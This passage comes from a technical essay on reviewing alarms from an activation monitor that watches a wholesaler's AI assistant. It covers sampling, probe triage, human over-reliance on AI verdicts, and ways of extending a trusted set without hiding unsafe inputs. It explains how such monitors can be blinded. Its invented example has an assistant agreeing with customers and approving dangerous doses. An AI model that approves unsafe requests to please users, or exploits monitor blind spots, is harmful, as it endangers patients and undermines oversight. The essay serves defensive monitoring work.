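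In a cluster of 2,000 messages, that would allow about 190 unsafe ones, more than twice the number expected among all 10,089 alarms, so the wholesaler has learned almost nothing from the sample. To rule out an unsafe share above 1%, the reviewer would have to read 299 messages and find every one harmless. Ruling out a share above 0.1% would take about 3,000.

A reviewer finds problems faster by reading messages that are more likely to be unsafe. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 messages are unsafe. A random sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them. But suppose ten of the 20 are among the 200 messages that score highest on a safety probe, such as one for replies that accept whatever dose the customer proposes. A random sample of 30 from those 200 has an 81% chance of including at least one unsafe message.

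The probe's disadvantage is that the other ten unsafe messages lie outside the top 200, so this sample cannot include them. If the 30 high-scoring messages are all harmless, the reviewer has learned only about those 200 messages, not the other 1,800.

The reviewer could look for messages at the edge of a cluster, which don't quite belong, by calculating each message's average similarity to the rest of its cluster and reading those with the lowest averages. Jiang and colleagues wrote descriptions partly from the most central texts, so a description is most likely to be wrong about messages at the edge. The reviewer could also read the messages that a language model, given only the descriptions, assigns to a different cluster. Both methods are plausible but less well supported than random sampling, because an unsafe message can be in the middle of a cluster, as message 2 nearly was.

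A reviewer with time for 60 messages might read 30 at random, 15 from the edges of the cluster and 15 with high probe scores. The reviewer should keep the three counts separate, because only the random sample supports a statement about the whole cluster. If one clinic sent half of the messages, the reviewer should also check that the sample includes messages from the other clinics.

After finding one unsafe message, the reviewer will want to find more like it, and search works better than clustering for this. Jiang and colleagues built a search method that takes a written description of a property, finds features with similar labels, and ranks texts by how strongly those features fire. When they searched for responses stuck in a repetitive loop, the dense embedding returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. Across six collections of 10,000 texts,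 the SAE search matched or beat the other methods, and combining it with the strongest of them beat any single method. It worked best on text similar to the SAE's training data, so it may do worse on the clinics' messages.

### Ranking answers for review with a probe

The 81% in that example depends on an invented probe. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how many errors reviewers would catch if a real probe decided which answers they read. Three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions that required calculations from companies' financial filings. Between 30% and 40% of the answers were wrong.

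Wang averaged each model's activations over the tokens of its answer, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, and trained a probe on these averages to separate right answers from wrong ones. The alternatives used only the model's outputs. One asked the model whether its answer was correct, and another was trained to combine that judgement with the probabilities the model had given to its tokens.

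Wang also sampled eight more answers to questions and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Of the confident answers, 15–23% were still wrong. These matter most for triage because nothing in the output suggests a problem. The table shows the share of errors that people would catch by reviewing the 20% of answers ranked as most suspicious:

| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
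|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, model's judgement of its own answer | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| All errors, combined output signals | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| All errors, probe | 45% | 38% | 44% |
| Confident errors, combined output signals | 25% | 11% | 22% |
| Confident errors, probe | 40% | 26% | 33% |

A random choice would catch 20% of the errors. The probe has a large advantage on confident errors but still misses most of them at this budget. Reviewing 30% of answers raises the share of all errors caught to 51–58%.

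If a probe ranked the wholesaler's alarms as well as it ranked Qwen's answers, the top fifth would contain about 2,018 messages, including 40 of the 90 unsafe ones. One in 50 of those messages would be unsafe, compared with one in 112 across all the alarms. The ranking would help a reviewer decide what to read first, but a reviewer who read only the top fifth would miss the other 50 unsafe messages. Wang likewise says the probe can prioritise answers but "does not certify" them.

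The wholesaler would probably need to train its own probe. When Wang trained the probe on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07–0.16, and it usually did worse than the output signals. The same kind of probe reached an AUROC of about 0.63 when Wang trained it on a copy of Qwen with random weights. Some of a probe's success therefore comes from surface features of the text, and 0.63 is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

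Several questions in Wang's data came from the same filing, and using questions from one filing for both training and testing inflated the AUROC by up to 0.03. For the wholesaler, avoiding this means keeping all of a clinic's messages in either the training set or the test set.

### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

However the wholesaler chooses the messages, a person has to judge them, and a feature report is useful only if it helps that person make better decisions. No controlled study appears to have tested whether reports using SAE features do this. The closest evidence comes from people judging security alerts.

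The largest trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested a Microsoft AI agent with 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without help. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open a short written justification, and emails it judged malicious came first in their queue. A third group of 59 got the emails in the same order as the second group but didn't know about the agent.

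The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. To make a malicious email look harmless, he changed the verdict and attached the justification from a genuinely harmless email of the same kind. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the justification written for a real one. This resembles a harmless-sounding feature label accompanying an unsafe message.

| Agent's verdict and analyst's response | Saw verdicts and justifications | Control group |
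|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious", analyst also right | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "not malicious", analyst also right | 86% | 65% |
| Wrong "malicious", analyst also wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Wrong "not malicious", analyst also wrong | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first and third rows could easily be due to chance, but the other two are clear. Reassuring verdicts prevented many false alarms. When those verdicts were wrong, however, analysts missed a malicious email almost three times as often.

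Seeing the verdicts did more harm than good on these 20 emails if one missed attack is worse than about 14 false alarms. Each queue contained 19 emails with a correct "not malicious" verdict and one with a wrong one. Seeing the verdicts prevented about four false alarms per queue ($19\times0.21$) but added 0.29 missed attacks. For the wholesaler, a wrong dose that reaches a patient is surely worse than 14 unnecessary checks.

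Bono instead recommends that analysts not review emails the agent judges "not malicious", because they tend to agree with those verdicts anyway. He estimates that they would then find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or 3.1 times as many under less favourable assumptions about the agent and the emails. In both cases, 83% of the improvement came from the shorter queue and 17% from the agent's verdicts and justifications. Skipping these reviews makes sense when a detector rarely misses an attack, but it would be dangerous with activation monitors that rank some unsafe inputs at chance level.

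The trial doesn't show how much of the over-reliance came from the justification, because the same group saw both the justification and the verdict. A feature report without a verdict might mislead people less. Microsoft was testing its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate the over-reliance.

A much smaller experiment suggests that showing people fewer features can help. *ContextBuddy* (2025) asked 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, to classify network traffic alerts. Each person judged four alerts with all of the data's features and four with only the features an AI assistant had selected. People were 86.5% accurate and took 142 seconds per alert with the selected features, compared with 65.4% and 187 seconds with all of them.

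That is a difference of 11 correct answers out of 52. Seven of the 11 came from the one kind of alert that was a false alarm, which nobody had recognised as such when all features were visible. Both conditions offered explanations of how features contributed to the prediction, so the experiment tests only the selection of features.

In a final round, participants could switch between the two views, and accuracy fell back to 65.4%. This round always came last, so fatigue may have contributed, but some participants also reported that the two views gave them conflicting evidence. Participants trusted the explanations slightly more with all features than with the selection, even though they made more mistakes, so trust is a poor measure of whether a report works. *AnomalyExplainerBot* (Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues, 2025) reports a questionnaire given to 13 users of a system that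 explains unusual log entries, seven of whom found its visualisations useless or never used them. Such a questionnaire can reveal usability problems, but it can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

People can also find an explanation helpful when it has led them to the wrong answer. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 participants judged whether an AI system was right about defects in photographs of products, and whether its explanation had helped. When the explanation was built from the named concepts that the system used for its prediction, participants rated it helpful but judged wrongly in 3.1% of responses. For two systems in which a language model explained the prediction afterwards, the figures were 11.7% and 18.4%. The gap may partly reflect how often each system's predictions were wrong, since an explanation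 is less likely to mislead people when the prediction is correct.

An explanation should help when it contains information that the reviewer doesn't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments by checking whether the explanations contained such information. They did for detecting deception, where all three kinds of explanation improved decisions, but they added very little for judging the sentiment of a text, where people improved little. By this reasoning, the label "veterinary medicine" is almost useless to someone who has just read a question about a dog. A rise in "agreement with the customer" across 400 replies could be useful, because nobody would notice it from a handful of transcripts.

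Some studies have shown people SAE features, but for other purposes. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent two-hour sessions exploring which features went with a classifier's predictions and errors. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators predicted when features would fire, which tests the features' labels. A trial of feature reports could borrow the design of *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), where 24 participants each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four kinds of explanation. In the new trial, one of the four conditions would have to show the messages alone, without features.

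### Read the messages before the labels

These findings are a reason to keep the report closed at first. A reviewer who has already seen "veterinary medicine, +79 points" will take every message about a dog as confirmation that nothing is wrong, much as the wrong labels and verdicts misled Bono's analysts. The DECODE study, in which an expert anchored on labels, is weaker evidence for the same precaution.

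The reviewer first reads the messages and the assistant's replies from the three samples described above, without seeing the cluster's description. They then write down a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, such as "These are new customers asking about animals, and the assistant checks their doses as carefully as anyone else's." A hypothesis like "This looks like a new topic" is too vague, because it would be true whatever the assistant did.

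The reviewer opens the features and labels only after writing a hypothesis. Unexpected features deserve the most attention, and a written hypothesis makes them easier to notice. For example, a reported rise in agreement would clearly conflict with a hypothesis that the assistant checks doses as usual. Noticing a conflict may also lead the reviewer to read more closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers hid an attention test inside an AI system's explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw it failed. In every one of those cases, the system's suggestion matched the participant's own first choice. The researchers suspect that people read explanations in detail mainly when the system disagrees with them. The task was also the easiest in the set, so people may read more carefully when they are unsure.

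The reviewer next tests the hypothesis by changing the messages. They take 20 questions about dogs and replace each dog with a person of the same weight, keeping everything else the same. If the anomaly score drops from 4 to 2.4, as it did for the dog message when its animal coordinate was reset to the mean, the topic explains most of the alarm. The reviewer then changes the proposed dose in the original messages to ten times the reference value. If the assistant approves seven of these 20 doses, it is unsafe with these customers, even if the topic explains the alarm. Making the same change to 20 pharmacists' messages would show whether the problem is new.

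Edits can also mislead reviewers. Changing "cat" to "person" in a question about a cat that weighs 4 kg may make the question stranger, and the new version could be flagged for that reason. Including some edits that change only the wording helps show how much the score moves when nothing important has changed.

Jiang and colleagues used such tests to find out what triggered the phrase "I hope it is correct" in Tulu 3. They varied five properties of their new prompts, and the phrase appeared when a problem had several parts and a named character. They also tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different model trained from the same base. It never used the phrase, which made it much more likely that Tulu had learned it from its own training data.

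A reviewer with access to the model's activations can suppress a feature instead of editing the text. If suppressing "animals" stops the alarm and leaves the replies unchanged, the feature explains the alarm and has little to do with the approvals. If suppressing "agreement with the customer" makes the assistant correct the wrong doses, that feature was helping to cause the approvals. The reviewer should also suppress a few random features, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, because any disturbance may change some replies. A lack of effect is weaker evidence, since another feature may carry the same information.

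A language model could do much of the preparation, such as collecting the samples and writing the edited messages. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked alongside the analysts in a security team. An AI companion gathered evidence from several systems and drafted reports, and the analysts made the final decision using their knowledge of the organisation. For the wholesaler, the model's draft should not propose a verdict, because a reassuring one strongly influenced Bono's analysts.

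### Two questions on the form

The review form should have separate fields for what explains the alarm and for evidence on whether the assistant's behaviour is safe. In the example, the reviewer enters "questions about animals" in the first field, which the edited messages support. In the second, the reviewer records that the assistant approved seven of 20 dangerous doses, and so escalates. If the form had only one field, "new veterinary customers" would look like a sufficient reason to accept.

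Conversely, the assistant may reject all 20 dangerous doses while nobody can explain the alarm. That is reassuring about doses, but the unexplained change may affect something the reviewer didn't think to test. The case stays undecided unless further tests cover the other ways the assistant could do harm.

A verdict can also apply to only part of a cluster. The reviewer might accept the ordinary questions about dogs once the assistant passes the dose test, but escalate every message, in any cluster, with an instruction to skip the reference table. For the accepted part, the reviewer should record on the form how many randomly chosen messages someone read and the largest unsafe share that is still plausible given that sample. Whoever decides whether to add those messages to the trusted set can judge the risk much better from "30 read, none unsafe, up to 10% possible" than from "accepted".

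## How can an accepted shift join the trusted set without hiding unsafe ones?

If the reviewer accepts the clinics' ordinary questions about dogs but the wholesaler doesn't add them to the trusted set, the monitor will keep flagging every such question. The reviewer will soon start closing veterinary alarms without reading them, which amounts to accepting everything the clinics send with no record of the decision. The wholesaler therefore has to expand the trusted set as its business grows. But every addition also makes the detector ignore inputs that it used to flag, and some of those may be unsafe.

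*Catching Every Ripple* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in payments. Customers legitimately switch from everyday purchases to holiday shopping, but fraudulent payments can go undetected among the holiday purchases. A detector has to learn the holiday pattern and still flag the fraud.

### What merging does to the old limits

The simplest extension is to pool the old and new inputs and calculate the mean and spread again. Take one direction in activation space, along which 900 trusted inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The wholesaler adds 100 accepted inputs centred at 6, also with variance 1. The new mean is 0.6. The new variance is the variance within the two groups plus the variance between them:

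$$1 + 0.9\times0.1\times6^2 = 4.24$$

The standard deviation has gone from 1 to 2.06. An unsafe input at 6 was 6 standard deviations from the mean and is now only $(6-0.6)/2.06 \approx 2.6$ away. With an alarm threshold of 3, the detector no longer flags it.

The merge doesn't end the false alarms either. The detector still flags anything above 6.8, which includes about 22% of the clinics' ordinary messages. An input at 3 lies three standard deviations from the centre of each group, and the trusted set contains hardly anything like it, yet it scores only 1.2.

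It makes little difference how far the new inputs are from the old ones. If they make up a fraction $p$ of the merged set and their centre is at distance $d$, an input at that centre scores

$$\frac{(1-p)\,d}{\sqrt{1+p(1-p)\,d^2}} < \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

For $p = 0.1$ the limit is 3, so an input at the centre of the accepted group can never exceed the threshold, however strange the group looked at first. For $p = 0.01$ the limit is about 10, and the clinics' typical message would score 5.1 and still raise an alarm. A merge this small would hide few unsafe inputs, but it would also do little to stop alarms about the accepted group.

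### Accepting a cluster, or only a feature

The wholesaler could instead keep the old distribution and store the accepted inputs as a second cluster, with its own mean and spread. The score is then the distance to the nearer cluster, measured relative to that cluster's spread.

A third option is feature-limited acceptance. The wholesaler names the features that may move, here "animals", and how far they may move, while all other directions keep their old limits. To score a new activation, the detector sets the accepted features back to their trusted averages:

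$$a' = a - \sum_{j\in A}(f_j-\bar f_j)\,d_j$$

Here $A$ contains the accepted features whose strengths are within the accepted ranges. The detector then compares the old Mahalanobis distance $D(a')$ with the old threshold.

To compare the options, measure the animal and agreement coordinates in trusted standard deviations from the trusted mean, and assume they are uncorrelated. The 100 new messages come from a large cluster in which the reviewer read 30 messages and found none unsafe. As the previous section explained, this can't rule out that almost 10% of the cluster is unsafe. Suppose that 10 of the 100 are in fact unsafe, with agreement centred at 4, while the other 90 have ordinary agreement. The scores are:

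| New input (animals, agreement) | Old trusted set | Merged | Separate cluster | Limited to "animals" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question about a dog (6, 0) | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Assistant approves a wrong dose for a dog (6, 4) | 7.2 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Unusual input in the opposite direction (−5, 0) | 5.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The separate cluster misses the wrong dose for the dog because its ten unsafe members raise its mean agreement to 0.4 and its standard deviation from 1 to 1.56. This is the merging problem on a smaller scale. Using the new mean with the old standard deviation would give a score of 3.6 and catch this case. Small clusters need a spread estimated from other data anyway, because 100 messages are too few to estimate one in several thousand coordinates. But this doesn't help if agreement is higher in all the accepted messages, because the increase is then part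 of the cluster's mean and counts as normal.

Merging catches the wrong dose only while the clinics' messages are a small part of the trusted set. If they made up half of it, with the same share of unsafe messages, the score would fall to 2.9. Merging has also widened the limits on the opposite side, although nobody accepted a shift in that direction.

Feature-limited acceptance does best here because the ten unsafe messages can't change the old limit on agreement. However, a new topic rarely moves just one feature. The clinics' messages also mention breeds, body weights and veterinary drugs, so the alarms will continue until somebody accepts each of those features. Any part of the shift in the reconstruction error can keep raising alarms too, because it has no named feature to accept. This is inconvenient but reasonable, since nobody could say what they would be accepting.

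The wholesaler could also use a probe direction for animals and ignore all movement along it, but this is riskier when directions overlap. Suppose the agreement feature has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and strength 4, so it contributes $(2.4, 3.2)$. Resetting only the animals feature leaves that contribution intact, with a score of 4. Ignoring all movement along the animal direction also discards the 2.4 that came from agreement, which lowers the score to 3.2.

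### What a permission for "animals" still lets through

Suppose the assistant miscalculates a dose for a dog while agreement and all other features stay at ordinary levels. The activation is $(6, 0)$, the same as for a harmless question, so feature-limited acceptance gives it a score of 0. The old monitor would have flagged this message, but only because it was about a dog. All three options lose this accidental protection, and no rule that uses only these two coordinates could restore it. The wholesaler would need a separate check on every reply, such as comparing the dose with a reference table.

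A permission also covers everything the feature fires on, including what its label leaves out. The "medical advice" feature from the section on labels fires on any instruction, so if the wholesaler accepted it, they would also permit more messages telling the assistant to skip the reference table.

Permissions can combine in ways that nobody reviewed. The wholesaler might accept "animals" for the clinics and "very high doses" for a cancer hospital. A message about a very high dose for a cat then has both features reset and may pass. The wholesaler could prevent this by limiting each permission to the customers whose messages the reviewer read. Zhu and colleagues similarly point out that a large payment can be typical in the holiday season and anomalous at other times.

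These comparisons are calculated from an invented example. In a real model, the results of feature-limited acceptance would also depend on how cleanly the SAE separates "animals" from everything else.

### OWAD, an update that asks people for labels

The closest tested precedent is OWAD, a system from computer security that Han, Wang and colleagues presented in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (2023). OWAD detects a shift in normal data, explains it and updates the anomaly detector, a neural network trained only on normal data. Han and colleagues argue that such a detector can't tell a harmless change from a real anomaly without labels, so people have to label some of the new samples. OWAD is designed to keep that number small.

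It first converts the detector's outputs into percentiles among known normal samples. For example, outputs of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Raw outputs often fall within a narrow range, which makes a shift hard to detect. When Han and colleagues skipped this step, the statistical test missed a real shift in both applications they checked.

To test for a shift, OWAD compares a histogram of the old percentiles with a histogram of the new ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical histograms. It then mixes the old and new samples, splits them at random into two groups many times, and calculates the divergence for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a divergence as large as the real one, OWAD reports a shift. This procedure, called a permutation test, makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

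To choose samples for labelling, OWAD tries to rebuild the new histogram from as many old samples and as few new ones as possible. Each sample gets a weight between 0 and 1, in the lists $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$, and OWAD minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(H_{\text{new}}\,\|\,H_{\text{rebuilt}}\big) + \lambda_1\,\frac{\|(1-m_{\text{old}})\oplus m_{\text{new}}\|}{N_{\text{old}}+N_{\text{new}}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{det}}$$

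The first term penalises differences from the new histogram. The second, where $\oplus$ joins the two lists, penalises dropping old samples and using new ones, because people have already checked the old ones. The last pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so that each sample is clearly either selected or not. In Han and colleagues' small illustration with five old and five new samples, OWAD keeps three old ones and selects only two new ones for a person to label. OWAD also selects any new sample whose output lies outside the range of the old outputs.

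The operator removes any anomalies from the selection, and OWAD retrains the detector on what is left. To keep the detector from forgetting what is still normal, the training loss includes a penalty for changing its parameters:

$$L' = L + \lambda_3\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i^{*}-\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a parameter's old value, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its new value, and $\Omega_i$ is its importance for the old samples. Old samples with low weights contribute little to $\Omega_i$, so the detector can forget patterns that no longer occur.

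OWAD explains a shift through representative samples, while a feature report explains it through units inside the network. An OWAD operator sees which logs have become normal and which have disappeared, but has to work out what they have in common. Feature labels would suggest an answer, but they could be wrong. Han and colleagues consider OWAD an improvement on CADE, which explains one unusual sample at a time and doesn't show how the data as a whole have changed.

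OWAD's selection also uses only the detector's output. A harmless new sample and an unsafe one with the same output fall into the same histogram bar, and the person may label only the harmless one. The unsafe one still doesn't join the reference set unread, because OWAD adds only new samples that somebody has labelled. The wholesaler would take a bigger risk if it added a whole cluster after reading 30 messages.

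### Fewer false alarms can mean more missed attacks

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on ten years of network traffic collected at Kyoto University, 214 days of logs from a supercomputer, and 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They report that labelling 10% of the new samples was enough for the traffic, 30% for the supercomputer logs, and 5% for the logins. For the traffic, that meant labelling 5,000 connections once a year. Many of the supercomputer logs were identical, so the first update needed fewer than a thousand labels. When nearly all samples were labelled, some competing methods did better than OWAD.

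The supercomputer results show how an update can hide anomalies. Each method could use labels for up to 30% of the new samples, and the table gives the errors in the first test period after the update:

| Method | False alarms | Missed anomalies | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 0.74 |
| Retraining on old and new samples | 2,238 | 233 | 0.74 |
| UNLEARN, which learns from the detector's errors | 3,350 | 105 | 0.68 |
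| TRANSCENDENT, which selects samples that fit the old data badly | 1,508 | 552 | 0.76 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 0.82 |

TRANSCENDENT removed 37% of the false alarms but missed four times as many anomalies as the detector with no update. Its F-score (F1) still rose slightly, so an operator who looked only at the F-score or the number of false alarms would have thought the update had worked. The comparison puts TRANSCENDENT at some disadvantage, because Han and colleagues had to adapt it from a different kind of task.

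OWAD reduced both false alarms and missed anomalies, but it reduced missed anomalies only slightly. It missed 34 and 35 anomalies in the next two periods, compared with 34 and 39 without an update. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it is better at removing false alarms.

Updating early also seems to help. In the third test period, the detector's F-score was about 0.65 if OWAD had updated it in the first period, but below 0.45 if it did so in the second. Han and colleagues suggest that a shift becomes harder to recover from as it grows. A wholesaler that delays extending its trusted set may have the same problem.

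They also tried OWAD on 18 weeks of logs from a Chinese electricity company's control system, which had over 20 devices. On one device, weekly false alarms rose from 45 in the first week to 1,678 in the last without an update, but to only 154 if OWAD updated the detector in week 9. On another, they rose from 68 to 3,103 without the update and to 98 with it. OWAD reported no shift on a third. For one device, OWAD selected about 200 logs, which an operator labeled and explained in about half an hour.

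The analysts used the selected logs to trace the first device's shift to changes in the number of users and in file transfers. The second device had restarted after a system update and now ran its services in a different order. Some other changes came from operators who had started a service and forgotten to close it. This is legal, but a company may not want its detector to treat it as normal, so deciding which shifts to accept requires a policy as well as an explanation of what caused them.

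Only false alarms could be counted in the deployment, because nobody knew which real anomalies the logs contained. By that measure, a detector that never raised an alarm would have done best. The trial therefore shows that the updates saved work, but not that the updated detector still caught real anomalies. Han and colleagues also left attacks on OWAD itself, and the effect of wrong labels, to future work.

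### A new pattern or a repeated anomaly?

OWAD relies on people to say what is normal, but some systems use repetition instead. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) presents AnDri, which looks for unusual stretches in measurements over time. In one example, a heart monitor's signal changes when a person starts to run, which is normal, but an irregular heartbeat during the run is not.

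AnDri keeps a list of normal patterns and marks each as active or inactive. For each pattern, it stores how far a new stretch of data may differ from it and how often the pattern must occur in recent data to stay active. It scores each new stretch by its distance from the nearest active pattern, so in effect it uses separate clusters.

When no known pattern fits the recent data, AnDri groups similar stretches that occurred close together in time. It accepts a group as a new normal pattern only if the group is large enough, differs enough from the existing patterns and occurs often enough. Otherwise it treats the stretches as anomalies. Grouping only stretches that are close in time lets it recognise patterns that are common for a short while but rare overall, such as heavy summer rain in a Canadian town.

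On four datasets, each with a single series of measurements, AnDri running online had an AUROC of 0.77–0.96, while the best competing method on each had 0.64–0.84. On two datasets with many measurements at once, it did about as well as the best competitor. Park and colleagues acknowledge that recurring anomalies can look like the start of a new normal pattern. When they allowed smaller groups, accuracy fell at a weather station with frequent heavy rain, because AnDri began to accept short spells of abnormal rainfall as normal.

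Repetition is weaker evidence of safety for the wholesaler than for a weather station. If the assistant approves wrong doses for forty clinics, those approvals could pass all of AnDri's tests because they are frequent, similar and close together in time. A minimum group size is still useful for deciding when to start a review, since one odd message doesn't justify changing the trusted set.

AnDri's other useful idea is to delay reporting. The first examples of a new pattern get high scores because the system has too few of them to recognise it. Park and colleagues give an example in which a short delay removes some of these false alarms. The wholesaler can hold the clinics' first messages as undecided for a week, provided a person checks the doses in the meantime.

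### When the detector labels its own data

Human labels take time, so *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) tries to label new samples automatically. The method trains a network on labelled examples of normal traffic and attacks. For each new sample, it measures how similar the sample's representation is to the average normal one, and labels the sample normal if that similarity is more typical of the old normal samples than of the old attacks. It then uses OWAD's permutation test and a variant of OWAD's sample selection.

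The update trains a copy of the network on the selected samples. An extra penalty keeps the similarities between samples in the copy close to those in the original, so that training on new traffic doesn't erase what the network learned from the old. Mousavipour and colleagues report F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's.

That figure is the best case, and some of the test data poorly represent a real change in normal behaviour. One experiment trained the system on traffic from 2017 and adapted it to traffic from 2019. The 2019 collection had so few normal samples that the researchers generated more, and 98% of the normal samples in the balanced version are synthetic. The researchers mostly interpolated between existing samples, so the synthetic ones add little variety. They checked the synthetic samples with plots, which can't show whether they behave like real new traffic.

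For the wholesaler, automatic labels would also remove the most important safeguard, human review. If the assistant approves a wrong dose for a dog, the detector may label the message as normal veterinary traffic. It would then learn from that label and become less likely to flag the next such message. A person who reads the message might catch the error before the detector learns from it.

### Extensions that someone can undo

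Each extension should create a new version of the trusted set and leave the old one intact. The new version's record should list the accepted messages and features, the permitted ranges, how many messages a person read, and the versions of the model and SAE. If an accepted message later turns out to be unsafe, the wholesaler can return to the earlier version and rescore everything that has arrived since then. OWAD drops old samples that no longer fit, so an operator who wanted this option would have to archive them separately. The OWAD experiments measured updates but did not test returning to an earlier version.

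People can also use old versions to see which flags an extension has silenced. The wholesaler could run both versions for a week and collect the messages that only the old one flags. If a random sample of these contains a dangerous approval, the permission is too wide.

Permissions should have expiry dates because some shifts are temporary. In the Los Alamos data, one user logged in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. A permanent permission for 362 destinations would also cover somebody who stole that account and logged in to hundreds of destinations. AnDri's inactive patterns are the nearest tested equivalent of expiry, although Park and colleagues measured them only as part of the whole system. AnDri reactivates an inactive pattern once it recurs often enough, but the wholesaler should ask a person to renew an expired permission. Permissions should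 also expire when the supplier updates the model.

### Unsafe cases that the detector must still catch

The wholesaler should keep a collection of known unsafe cases and rerun them every time it extends the trusted set. The collection should include the seven dangerous doses that the assistant approved during the review, since they share the topic the wholesaler is about to accept. The messages should be stored as text, because stored activations would be out of date after a model update. If the extension stops three of the seven from being flagged, the wholesaler can narrow the permission or rely on a separate dose check for those three.

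This safeguard has the best support. Han and colleagues did something similar when they scored each updated detector on labelled logs, which revealed the additional anomalies that TRANSCENDENT missed. But the safeguard can't prove that an extension is safe. If the detector catches all of 20 retained cases, it could still miss as many as 14% of similar cases, and the test doesn't cover kinds of harm that are absent from the collection. The wholesaler should also keep these cases out of any data it uses to set thresholds or ranges, or the test will become too easy.

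### Many small extensions

If ten extensions of the trusted set each move its mean by 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction, the mean moves by 3 standard deviations in total, even though no single extension looks alarming compared with the version before it. Gradual contamination of the accepted inputs can shift a detector's baseline in the same way. The wholesaler should therefore compare each new version with both the original and the previous one, and set a limit on total movement that only a new review can raise.

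OWAD's penalty on parameter changes is a related idea that improved the F-score by about 2%. But the penalty limits each update separately. After an update, the kept samples become the reference for the next test, so OWAD doesn't measure how far the detector has moved since the beginning.

With feature-limited acceptance, the old mean and spread stay fixed, but the permissions accumulate. A detector that ignores increases in 300 features may have little left to monitor. The limit should apply to the number and width of the permissions, and features on the safety watch list, such as "agreement with the customer", should never receive a permission automatically.

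### A second reader

A second reviewer should approve each extension, since one mistaken verdict can suppress many later alarms. If the second reviewer reads the same 30 messages, they may catch an unsafe reply that the first misjudged. If they read 30 different messages from the same large cluster and also find nothing unsafe, the highest plausible unsafe share falls from about 10% to 5%. Reading a few of the same messages and mostly new ones would provide some of both benefits.

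The second reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the first one's, because analysts in Bono's trial often followed a reassuring verdict that was wrong. The advice in that trial came from an AI agent, so the trial supports this precaution only indirectly. None of the experiments with OWAD, AnDri or automatic labels measured whether a second reviewer catches bad extensions. The wholesaler could measure this by occasionally adding a known unsafe message to a batch waiting for approval and counting how often each reviewer notices it.
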